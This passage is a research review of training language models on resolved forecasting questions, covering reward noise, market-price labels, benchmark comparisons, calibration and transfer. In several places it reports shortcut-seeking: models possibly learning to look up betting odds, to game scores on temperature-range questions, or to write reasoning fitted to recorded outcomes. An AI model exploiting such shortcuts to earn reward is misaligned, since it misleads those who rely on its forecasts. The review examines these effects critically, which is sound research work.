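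In mathematics, a single check settles whether an answer is right, as with the baker's problem, but in the forecasting example the worse forecast gets the higher reward on 30% of questions. On the other 70%, a forecast of 100% would get a higher reward than the correct forecast of 70%. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* argues that it is hard to get the right answer to a difficult mathematics problem through bad reasoning, but a forecaster can often earn a high reward by moving closer to 0% or 100%.

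Sampling more attempts at a question does not average out the luck, because the same outcome determines every attempt's reward. A fluke outcome affects all 16 or 32 rewards. Very large groups can make matters worse. Levy, writing as ivy0, warns that such a group will include a forecast of 0% and another of 100%, so one of the extremes always gets the top reward. This is mainly a problem for smaller models, whose attempts vary more.

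ivy0 nevertheless considers noise a solved problem, by analogy with a language model's initial training on text. A model that predicts the next word well still gets a penalty when the author made a typing error. Training works anyway because such errors average out, especially if each update is smaller than the last. The argument is right that noise alone does not push a model in the wrong direction on average. But a model sees vastly more words in its initial training than it will ever see resolved questions, and the calculation above shows how many outcomes the averaging can require.

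### Replacing answers with coin tosses

Levy tested directly how much this noise harms training, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset as artificial forecasts. Levy kept the problems with answers between 25 and 75, then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small model, in three ways.

In the regular version, the reward depended on the squared distance between the model's answer and the true one. In the randomised version, Levy used the true answer as the probability of a random result. If the true answer was 40, the program recorded 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise, and the reward depended on the distance from that result. Answering 40 still earned the highest reward on average, but the reward was never calculated from 40 itself. The third version rewarded the model only for using the correct format, which shows how much it would improve without any information about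 the answers. In all three versions, Levy measured how often the model gave the true answer.

| Reward | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| True answer | about 0.75 |
| Weighted coin toss | about 0.65 |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

The coin-toss figure is an average over several runs of 512 problems each, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Levy repeated this version because the first two runs, which differed only in their coin tosses, disagreed. One ended close to the format-only result and the other close to the regular one.

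Levy concludes that the noise was usually harmful, because the coin-toss average is below the format-only result. The evidence for harm is thin, since that gap is only one standard deviation. The gap between coin tosses and true answers is four standard deviations, so it is much less likely to be luck. It would be surprising if the model had learned much from coin tosses on 512 problems, since by the formula above, that many outcomes are barely enough to detect a consistent error of about nine points.

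Using the outcomes of real events as the reward gave an even worse result. Levy trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models repeatedly settled on answering 50% to every question, which takes no skill.

Levy's October 2026 note weakens both results. The experiments used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and Levy now regrets not removing that step. The division does no comparable damage when the true answer is fixed, so it would have affected the comparison unevenly. Some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.65 may come from the division rather than the noise.

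Other results also suggest that the collapse to 50% was avoidable. Turtel and colleagues improved a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on real outcomes. Levy later succeeded with real outcomes after building better search tools for the model, according to ivy0. Poor access to information may have been as much of an obstacle as luck, since a model that finds nothing useful about an event has little basis for predicting anything other than 50%.

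### When outcomes damage the reasoning

Luck can affect the model's written reasoning as well as its forecasts, because the reward applies to the whole attempt. If an outsider wins an election, training reinforces the arguments that led the model to give the outsider a high probability, whether or not they were sound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that a model may learn to write explanations that fit the recorded outcome instead of the evidence available when it made the forecast.

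*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports this kind of damage in American football forecasts. At any point in a game, the model had to state the probability that the team with the ball would win. Football is a convenient test because betting markets provide a strong independent estimate of the same probability.

Training on the final result of each game failed for two reasons. Each result is one random outcome whose probability the model is trying to estimate, so the rewards pulled the model towards whatever had happened. And when the model reasoned in words before answering, training on the final probability made its reasoning incoherent.

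Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result with the share of past teams that won from a similar situation. This reward still comes from recorded outcomes but depends far less on luck. If the true chance of winning is 70%, a single result has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points, while the win rate across 100 similar situations from separate games has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

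They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning. In one version, the model gave a probability without writing any reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning first, but training adjusted only the final forecast. The first version, a 7-billion-parameter model, became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. The second version's reasoning stayed coherent, and its forecasts still followed from it.

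These remedies offer limited help for teaching reasoning from outcomes. The best-calibrated model did not reason in words, and the other version protected its reasoning by leaving it out of the training. A simple table of past results also matched the trained model's Brier score, so the model may have learned little more than the table contains. The method also depends on a long record of similar situations. Thousands of football teams have held a small lead late in a game, but there is no comparable record for the choice of a Ukrainian prime minister. Even where a record exists, researchers have to decide which situations count as similar, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that small groups of similar situations bring back some of the noise.

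### Asking for more than yes or no

Questions with more possible answers can provide more information per event. If eight candidates are equally likely to become prime minister, the winner's name carries three bits, while the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one. Lucky guesses also become rarer. Chandak and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions make noisy rewards because even bad reasoning has about a 50% chance of reaching the right answer.

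One experiment compared question formats by training Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, 20,000 open-ended questions from Forbes articles, or 10,000 of each. On open-ended validation questions, the model's adapted Brier score (higher is better) rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after open-ended training, 0.065 after mixed training and only 0.004 after yes-or-no training.

But the advantage did not carry over to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model improved on these after yes-or-no or mixed training, but not after training on open-ended questions alone. The researchers therefore added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to OpenForesight for their final model. The comparison also mixes the effects of format and source. The open-ended training questions came from the same pipeline as the validation questions, while the Manifold questions went back five years, so the model may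 already have known many of the answers.

Trainers can also get more information from an event by asking for a date or a number. They can ask when something will happen, rather than whether it will happen by June, and score the probabilities the model gives to every possible date. If the event is equally likely to fall on any of 32 days, the date carries five bits of information. ivy0 recommends training on date questions even for models that will later face yes-or-no questions, partly because it keeps a forecast of 0% or 100% from scoring best by default.

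### Using market prices to reduce luck

Market prices remove the luck of the outcome altogether, and Levy's main experiment shows how fast a model can learn from them. Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, gave the model a short summary of the relevant news, and rewarded forecasts close to the current price. If the price implies a probability of *m* and the model says *p*, the reward is

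*m* ln *p* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*),

and higher is better. Anyone who always says 50% gets −0.69, whatever the price.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

After one pass through the questions, all three Qwen models scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic. However, they had started out worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, and Claude was only slightly better than that forecaster. Much of the early gain could have come from no longer making extreme forecasts. The scores also measure agreement with the market rather than accuracy about events.

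The larger Qwen models finished no higher than the smallest, allowing for variation between runs. Levy concludes that the news summaries had become the limit on performance. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in a way that met the question's criteria, and the trained model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was below 1%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models.

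*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* argues that market prices make better labels than outcomes when the training set contains few similar events, and worse ones when it contains many. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the market is consistently five points off. The share of Yes outcomes among *n* similar events has a typical error of √(0.21/*n*), which falls below five points once *n* exceeds 84. A trainer with fewer events than that would do better with the price.

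As a compromise, the same paper suggests grading an early forecast against a later market price. One of its examples is a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by the following June. By February, the market price would reflect any tests since December but would not yet have jumped to 0 or 1. In the paper's simulations, such a price was sometimes a better label than either the December price or the final outcome.

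These gains come at the cost of supply, since busy markets exist for only a small share of events.

### Several forecasts from one event

A trainer can also reuse an event by asking about it on different dates. A forecast made six weeks before an election draws on different evidence from one made two days before, but the same result can grade both. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training cases this way, almost four per event. For each date, the model searched a news archive that stopped at that date and then gave its probabilities.

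For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model with the same settings but only one date per event, divided evenly between early, middle and late dates. On events from March to May 2026, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 (on the scale from 0 to 2). Training lowered it to 0.668 with one date per event and to 0.626 with several. Accuracy was 47.2% with one date and 50.5% with several.

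The benefit of using several dates was greatest for early forecasts.

| Time before the event resolved | Extra improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

When a model forecasts an event early, it has the least evidence and the most to learn about weighing it. Shortly before the event resolves, the news often makes the outcome fairly clear, so training can improve the forecast less.

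The extra cases reduce the effect of luck less than new events would. If an election ends in an upset, the model is penalised for all four of its forecasts, even if each was sensible. The additional dates do give it practice with more kinds of evidence. Ye and colleagues also tried letting the model keep notes from one date to the next, which might have taught it to revise its forecasts as news came in. This version scored 0.630, slightly worse than starting afresh each time. They suspect this is because each forecast earned its own reward, so the model got no direct reward for writing notes that helped later.

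## Does training on outcomes make better forecasters?

In nearly every published experiment, training on resolved questions improved a model's forecasts, and small open models often became about as accurate as much larger ones. Much of the improvement came from more sensible levels of confidence. On questions about world events, though, market prices were still more accurate than every trained model that researchers compared with them.

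### Training on past events

The 2025 Polymarket experiments by Turtel and colleagues used the most training questions. Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 and lowered its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) had a Brier score of 0.202 and a calibration error of 0.093. The model's lead over o1 in Brier score is fragile, since the 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts. Another version of the model, trained with GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, scored 0.192, which was not a statistically significant improvement on o1.

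The researchers also simulated bets. For each test question, a program bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, paying the market price plus one cent for costs. The trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money this way, because a bet only requires the price to be wrong in the direction the forecaster expects. Almost all of the profit came from markets priced between 40 and 60 cents. When prices were near $0 or $1, the model's bets did no better than chance. The untrained model also made a profit, despite a far worse Brier score than the market's. This may be because some of the recorded prices were out of date, since the test excluded only markets with no trading.

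In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 generated questions and measured a larger gain. On 293 Metaculus questions, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, and the calibration error halved, from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, a model from April 2025 with seven times as many parameters, scored 0.211. People wrote the Metaculus questions, so the gain could not have come from learning patterns specific to the program that wrote the training questions. On 500 questions from that program, the score improved less, from 0.243 to 0.198. The trained model made one forecast per question, and taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model hardly helped. But the starting score of 0.247 is barely better than answering 50% every time, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

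Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B, the final model of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, on their 302 open-ended test questions about events from May to August 2025. The questions come from five news outlets that supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster-8B had a better adapted Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), a model about 15 times its size. It named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, but less often than some other large models. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster-8B beat DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025), but GPT-OSS-120B did much better than all three.

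Mantic's experiment, which Thinking Machines published, started from GPT-OSS-120B itself. It used a Metaculus score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for complete confidence in what turns out to be true. If *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*).

Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8. That is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 69% on every question instead of 65%. The best untrained model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), scored slightly lower than the trained model. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had resolved Yes. A forecaster who gave that probability for every question would have scored 22.3.

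The trained model's forecasts also differed from those of other models in a way that made them useful to combine. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 (August 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025). Mantic seems to have chosen this mixture using the test questions, which would make the mixture look better than it is.

Ye and colleagues measured GLM-4.5-Air's improvement from 0.731 to 0.626, on the scale from 0 to 2, using Forecast-Dojo, a set of Polymarket events with a searchable archive of dated news. The model also improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on 343 questions from FutureX, a benchmark that collects questions about upcoming events from many websites. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) scored 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.497 on FutureX. On Forecast-Dojo, the market scored about 0.4 better than both models on the logarithmic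 score.

Levy has since trained DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger open model from August 2025, on real outcomes. During training, the model could search a simulated internet of old Wikipedia revisions, dated news, archived web pages, and financial and search-trend data that stopped at the forecast date. Levy tested it on 100 questions from the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the source of the FrontierMath question. The model's Brier score kept improving as Levy spent several thousand dollars on training, and ended up much better than those of large closed models given the same tools. One version entered live Metaculus contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. Levy says it still fell short of the best AI forecasting systems, which combine elaborate research with forecasts from several models.

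### Training on events that have not happened yet

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids backtesting by using questions about upcoming events. Each day, its system collects events from 72 websites and turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are unverifiable, trivial or unsafe. The system then picks 500 that cover a range of subjects with few near-duplicates.

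At 8 p.m., the model being trained makes four attempts at each question, searching the web at least once per attempt. The system stores every attempt, including the searches. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, it looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model with GRPO. On average, 36% of the questions had no retrievable outcome by then because of slow reporting, postponements or cancellations, so the researchers discarded them. At that rate, eight days of training would have used about 2,600 outcomes.

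Han and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the original models and all eight daily versions on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from one day's version to the next. They also ran a harder test for five days, with up to 50 questions a day, including multiple-choice and numerical ones. All three models did better after training, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 (early 2026) with web search.

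It is less clear what the models learned. They could not look up outcomes that did not exist yet, but Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets or betting sites. Training may therefore have taught the models to look up the odds. A model can also easily improve its score on questions like the one about Dallas by learning to give two-degree ranges low probabilities, because the temperature usually falls outside any given range.

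### Comparing the results

The figures in this table are Brier scores unless marked otherwise.

| Experiment and model | Training questions | Test | Before and after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter model | 110,000 | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 → 0.190 | o1 (December 2024) 0.202; market 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 → 0.179 | Qwen3-235B (April 2025) 0.211 |
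| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Qwen3-8B | about 54,000 | 302 open-ended questions | More accurate and better calibrated | Better adapted Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) |
| Mantic, GPT-OSS-120B | about 10,000 | Metaculus tournament, spring 2025 | 38.6 → 45.8 points (higher is better) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) slightly lower |
| Han and colleagues, three small models | 500 a day for 8 days | 500 next-day questions | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration improved | Sometimes ahead of GPT-5.4 (early 2026) on a separate test |
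| Ye and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | 230 events, several dates each | 0.731 → 0.626 (scale 0 to 2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) 0.624 |
| Afifi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | 265 Polymarket questions | Calibration error 0.185 → 0.128; final Brier score 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 0.256; market 0.189 |

The bottom row shows that beating a leading model can mean little. Afifi and colleagues' model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, but answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten both. The test was deliberately hard, with only questions whose market price was between 10% and 90%, so there were few obvious answers to improve the average. The lead of 0.002 is also far too small to confirm with 265 questions. It would be statistically significant only if the two models' forecasts were usually within about two percentage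 points of each other.

Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from every model. When the models could look up the price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding it worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the Qwen model's by about 0.04, whether or not it had been trained. These changes are several times larger than any effect of training in the experiment. A researcher can therefore change which model ranks first by choosing which models get the price.

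### Better calibration or better judgement?

The Brier score includes a penalty for poor calibration, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and how often the events happened. Separating out this penalty shows how much of an improvement comes from calibration. The published calibration errors are average unsquared gaps, but squaring them gives a rough estimate of the penalty.

For the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, the penalty falls from about 0.218² = 0.047 to 0.104² = 0.011. This accounts for 0.036 of the total improvement of 0.068, or a little over half. For the 2025 Polymarket experiments, the same calculation accounts for only 0.004 of 0.025, and combining seven forecasts probably explains some of the rest. Both estimates are rough because they are calculated as if the gaps were equally large at every level of confidence.

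The models also predicted the right outcome more often, so better calibration cannot be the whole explanation. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and OpenForecaster-8B answered correctly more often than the model it started from.

Consistency between forecasts improved less evenly. Chandak and colleagues gave OpenForecaster-8B sets of related questions about events up to 2028 and checked whether its probabilities were consistent with each other. One rule was that the probability of two events both happening should be consistent with the probability of each one separately. On a measure of how much a trader could earn from the contradictions, violations of this rule fell by 75%, but violations of a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, rose by 46%. Across all ten rules, the average violation fell by 15% on this measure and by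 4% on a second one.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends a simple control for such experiments, an external calibrator trained with the same data and computing budget. The calibrator is a formula, fitted to past forecasts, that adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. If events that a model gives a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, the formula changes 90% to 75%. Any advantage the trained model keeps over the adjusted forecasts must come from something beyond calibration.

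Models with similar scores may have learned different things. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as rewards and estimated each model's bias (a consistent lean towards Yes or No), information (how closely its forecasts follow real signals) and noise (random variation). Several models reached similar overall scores with different combinations of the three.

### Swapping the evidence and the reader

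Ye and colleagues separated the search for evidence from its use. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air retrieved before training and those it retrieved afterwards, then had four models forecast from each set without searching. Any difference between two models' scores on the same set comes from how they use the articles, and a difference between one model's scores on the two sets comes from the articles themselves.

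| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

With the same articles, the trained GLM model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. The articles found after training improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Training therefore improved scores about four times as much by making the model better at forecasting from given articles as by making it better at finding them. The articles found after training helped all four models that read them, including models from other companies, so the benefit was not specific to the model that found them.

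Without articles, the trained model was still ahead by 0.035. It had no evidence to weigh, so this part of its advantage must come from better default probabilities. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than that and the trained model scored about the same, which suggests that training mainly removed unjustified confidence. If the two effects are additive, only about 0.024 of the advantage came from using the articles better.

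The swap leaves some of the improvement unexplained. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it searched and forecast as usual, but 0.702 when it was given its own saved articles. The trained model scored almost the same either way. About 0.03 of the total gain may therefore come from the trained model handling long searches better.

Better instructions can provide part of the benefit without training. Ye and colleagues also tried an existing procedure in which the untrained model updates a written probability and a list of evidence as it searches. This improved its Forecast-Dojo score from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half of the gain from training. The improvement on FutureX was much smaller, from 0.612 to 0.592.

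### The information ceiling

A model trained to forecast from fixed news summaries should improve for a while and then stop, because the information in the summaries limits how accurate it can be. If a summary leaves out the latest poll, for example, the model can't learn what the poll found through more training.

When Levy trained three sizes of Qwen model on market prices, all three plateaued at about the same score. Levy later found that this score depended on how much context the summaries contained.

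Mantic's results also fit this explanation. The model gained 7 points from training when it had prepared research and special tools for expressing its forecast, but only 3 points without them. The version without them never reached the score that the other version had before training, so the research and tools helped more than the training did. Mantic added them together, so their separate effects are unknown. They probably also made the training more useful, since the model had more evidence to learn from.

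In the tests behind OpenForecaster-8B, retrieved news raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across a range of models, but the benefit levelled off after five short passages. Background knowledge may matter too. The scores of both trained and untrained models fell gradually from May to August 2025. The news was no older for later questions, since every question came with news up to a month before its resolution date. But the later questions were further from the models' initial training, so what the models had learned there may have been going out of date.

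A model that learns to search well can get past the limits of a fixed summary. The reader swap suggests that searching well is the harder skill to teach. Having articles improved the trained GLM model's score from 0.765 to 0.628, but only 0.014 of that improvement came from training its search. Afifi and colleagues' model learned to cut its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, mainly by repeating fewer that had returned nothing useful. Levy found that search training can be shorter than the eventual task. A model trained with as few as three tool uses per question did well when allowed ten.

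### Weak points in the evidence

Few independent teams have repeated these results. When Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster training method to GLM-4.5-Air, its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. They suggest that training on fixed passages taught the model to research less, since its tool use fell from 12.4 to 8.3 calls per forecast. This evidence against the method is inconclusive, because the model's accuracy rose slightly, its FutureX score improved from 0.612 to 0.583, and the confidence intervals on Forecast-Dojo overlap. Ye and colleagues also had a competing method of their own. Still, the gains in the original experiments may not carry over to a different model that has to do its own research.

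Most of the test sets are small, and several in the table have fewer than the 340 or so questions needed to detect a consistent error of ten percentage points. The improvement over the untrained model is still often large enough to be convincing. On Forecast-Dojo, the 95% confidence interval was 0.685 to 0.777 before training and 0.574 to 0.677 after it. But rankings of rival models depend on much smaller differences. The rivals in the table also date from December 2024 to early 2026, so the table doesn't show how the trained forecasters compare with the strongest models of late 2026.

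In some of the backtests, the model may have had information about the test period. Mantic tested its model on a tournament from the spring of 2025, but its training questions run until December of that year, so the model may have learned facts about the test period from research prepared for later questions. The test forecasts in *Future-as-Label* begin in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so the model may already have known some of the outcomes. The untrained model would have had the same advantage there, so this would distort the measured gain from training less than the final score.

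A forecast can also score well despite poor research. In one example published by Afifi and colleagues, the trained model had to predict, as of 11 June, whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It searched for news, but the filter against leakage rejected the pages it tried to open. It was left with material from 2024, and partway through the attempt it still described that year's American election as undecided in its notes. The meeting did not happen, so the model's answer of 20% received a Brier score of 0.04.

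Three companies involved in this research benefit commercially if training on outcomes appears to work. They are Lightning Rod Labs, which was behind the two Turtel experiments in the table; Mantic, whose business is forecasting; and Thinking Machines, whose service trained Mantic's model. The academic experiments also suggest that the training works, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

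Contests on unresolved questions avoid most of these problems, but few models trained to forecast have been tested in them. Mantic's best result came from a system that combined extensive research with ordinary language models that had no forecasting training. It beat the combined forecast of the participants in the Metaculus Cup in the autumn of 2025.

A smaller contest that autumn gave mixed results. One developer spent $1,670 training OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) on 344 questions, with 60% of the reward for accuracy and 40% for the quality of the reasoning. On 35 tournament questions, the trained version averaged 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for a Metaculus bot that used the ordinary o4-mini. The trained version did better on the nine numerical questions (14.6 points against 9.3) and worse on the 26 yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4). The effect of training can't be isolated from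 these results, because the sample was small and the two bots used different research procedures.

One of the trained model's worst mistakes suggests a tendency that training had not corrected. The question was whether the Metaculus community's forecast about a change to American tax credits would rise above 5.7%. The model found analyses by several law firms reporting that the change was already law, and it forecast 74% on the assumption that other forecasters would notice. They didn't notice in time, and the question resolved No. The ordinary bot had forecast 15%.

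### Rewarding the research instead of the outcome

Outcomes may not be essential for training a good forecaster. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, published in November 2026, describes a model rewarded only for how it researches a question. The researchers examined 150 attempts by advanced models at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with clear reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. The errors they looked for may instead have little effect on forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

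Their model, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, works in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence, its current probability and the information still missing. It then discards the pages it has read and continues from the summary. A judge model marks each stage on its searches, its treatment of evidence, its reasoning, its probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. The average mark, from 0 to 1, is the reward, but a serious fault such as an invented fact scores −1. The judge is not shown the outcome, so training does not have to wait for it.

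The researchers tested each step on live questions, 126 from Polymarket and 229 from ForecastBench, a benchmark that issues new questions every two weeks. They used two training methods, GRPO and the older PPO, which also learns to predict the reward an attempt will receive.

| Version | Polymarket Brier score | ForecastBench Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| With summaries, no training | 0.193 | not tested |
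| Also trained to imitate example attempts | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| Also trained on the judge's marks, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Also trained on the judge's marks, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Market price | 0.134 | not available |

On the Polymarket questions, most of the improvement came from the summaries and the imitation, before any reinforcement learning. The judge's marks made a bigger difference on ForecastBench, but mainly with PPO. On FutureX, the GRPO version did better than the PPO version.

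The PPO version beat GPT-5.5 (April 2026), which scored 0.205 on Polymarket and 0.184 on ForecastBench, and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026), which scored 0.172 and 0.175. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) was 0.048 on ForecastBench but only 0.006 on Polymarket, which is too little to mean much on 126 questions. None of these other models used the summaries, which had improved the untrained Qwen model by 0.028 on Polymarket. The comparison also doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it is not yet clear which reward produces the better forecaster.

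## Do the gains reach reasoning outside forecasting?

Training on world events can make a model better calibrated on questions that aren't about the future. Almost nobody has published a test of whether it also helps a model solve problems it could not solve before, so that remains unknown. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from within forecasting, where researchers changed the form of the question but kept the task, and even then the gains sometimes didn't carry over.

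### From one question format to another

A forecasting question about a vote can be yes-or-no or open-ended. If the question is whether Ukraine's parliament will confirm Yulia Svyrydenko by 17 July, the model estimates the probability of that one result. If the question is whom parliament will confirm, the model has to think of candidates, pick one and judge how likely that person is. If training taught a general skill of judging what will happen, practice with either format should help with the other.

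In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training on one question format mostly did not improve forecasts in the other. Yes-or-no training improved open-ended forecasts only about a seventh as much as open-ended training did, and open-ended training did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. Training on a mixture improved both, so the two kinds of training are compatible, though they seem to teach different things.

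The recipe for the final model gives the same impression. Chandak and colleagues put its 2,000 yes-or-no questions together at the end of training rather than spreading them evenly, which would have put fewer than 10 in each batch of 256. They describe separate batches as crucial for good yes-or-no forecasts. Part of the reason may be that rewards range from −1 to 2 for open-ended forecasts but only from −1 to 0 for yes-or-no forecasts, so the open-ended questions would probably have dominated a mixed batch.

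Han and colleagues had more success. Their three small models trained only on yes-or-no questions but improved on the harder five-day test. A full day of the test had 5 yes-or-no questions, 10 with three or four options, 15 with five to 26 options, and 20 with numeric answers. One question was which of 22 words and phrases would come up in Google's next earnings call, and another was the price of a crossbred pig in yuan per kilogram. Han and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the models became better at prediction in general.

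The models may have carried over simpler skills than judgement, such as searching the web and giving usable answers. Training gave them practice in searching, and it gave the lowest possible reward to any attempt that ended without a valid probability. Both skills would help in any format. So would looking up betting odds, which the researchers did not prevent. One test question was about a Japanese football match, for which betting sites usually publish odds. Han and colleagues report a single overall score for each of the five days, so it is unclear which formats improved.

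The set-ups may explain why the results differ. Chandak and colleagues supplied the news articles, so their model could improve only in how it used them. Han and colleagues' models could also improve their searches, which helps whatever the answer format. Testing this would require scoring the same trained model in every format, with and without search.

Transfer can also fail when the format stays the same but the source of the questions changes. Levy found that training on prices from busy markets carried over poorly to other questions. Later versions of Levy's model seemed to generalise best to the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament. They were trained on a wide variety of questions, including whether someone would regret a personal decision, but they also had the most training, so variety may not be the reason.

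### Consistency between forecasts

If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, it has made a mistake that is clear before the outcome is known. Consistency checks test for such contradictions. They are somewhat closer to a test of general reasoning than a forecasting score is, because the rules of probability apply equally to a diagnosis or a court case.

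Chandak and colleagues ran ten checks from Paleka's group on their model, without giving it any news. The checks used two measures. The arbitrage measure is based on a trader's earnings. In the example above, the trader could sell a bet on each side for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. The frequentist measure is a statistical test of how far the forecasts depart from the rule. The table shows both measures before and after training, and lower is better.

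| Rule | Arbitrage measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.043 → 0.063 | 0.198 → 0.271 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 0.030 → 0.020 | 0.157 → 0.131 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.010 → 0.003 | 0.048 → 0.029 |
| The forecast for "A and B" fits those for A and B | 0.016 → 0.004 | 0.063 → 0.037 |
| The forecast for "A or B" fits those for A and B | 0.022 → 0.019 | 0.094 → 0.120 |
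| The chance of "A and B" is the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 0.039 → 0.033 | 0.227 → 0.222 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.036 → 0.035 | 0.256 → 0.258 |
| Average of all ten rules | 0.031 → 0.026 | 0.172 → 0.165 |

The three rules left out of the table improved on both measures. The paper's main text gives average improvements of 44% and 19% and refers to the same appendix for details, but improvements of only 15% and 4% follow from the table. The ten individual results average to the smaller figures, so those are more reliable.

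The simplest of the ten rules, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, is the one on which the model did clearly worse after training. Without that rule, the average arbitrage violation would have fallen by 25%. Training may have lowered the model's probabilities in general, because most guesses at an open-ended question are wrong and so training usually rewards low confidence. For example, a model that used to give an event 60% and its opposite 40% might now give them 45% and 30%, which add up to only 75%.

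The same change would make other contradictions look smaller. If the model had given 60% and 40% to two wordings of one question, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 15 even if the model were no better at recognizing that they were the same question. Some of the improvement in the table could therefore come from lower probabilities instead of better logic. Comparing the average forecast before and after training would help settle this.

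### Science, law and general knowledge

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster-8B on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in subjects including law, economics, mathematics and physics. The model answered all the questions without retrieved articles and gave its confidence in each answer.

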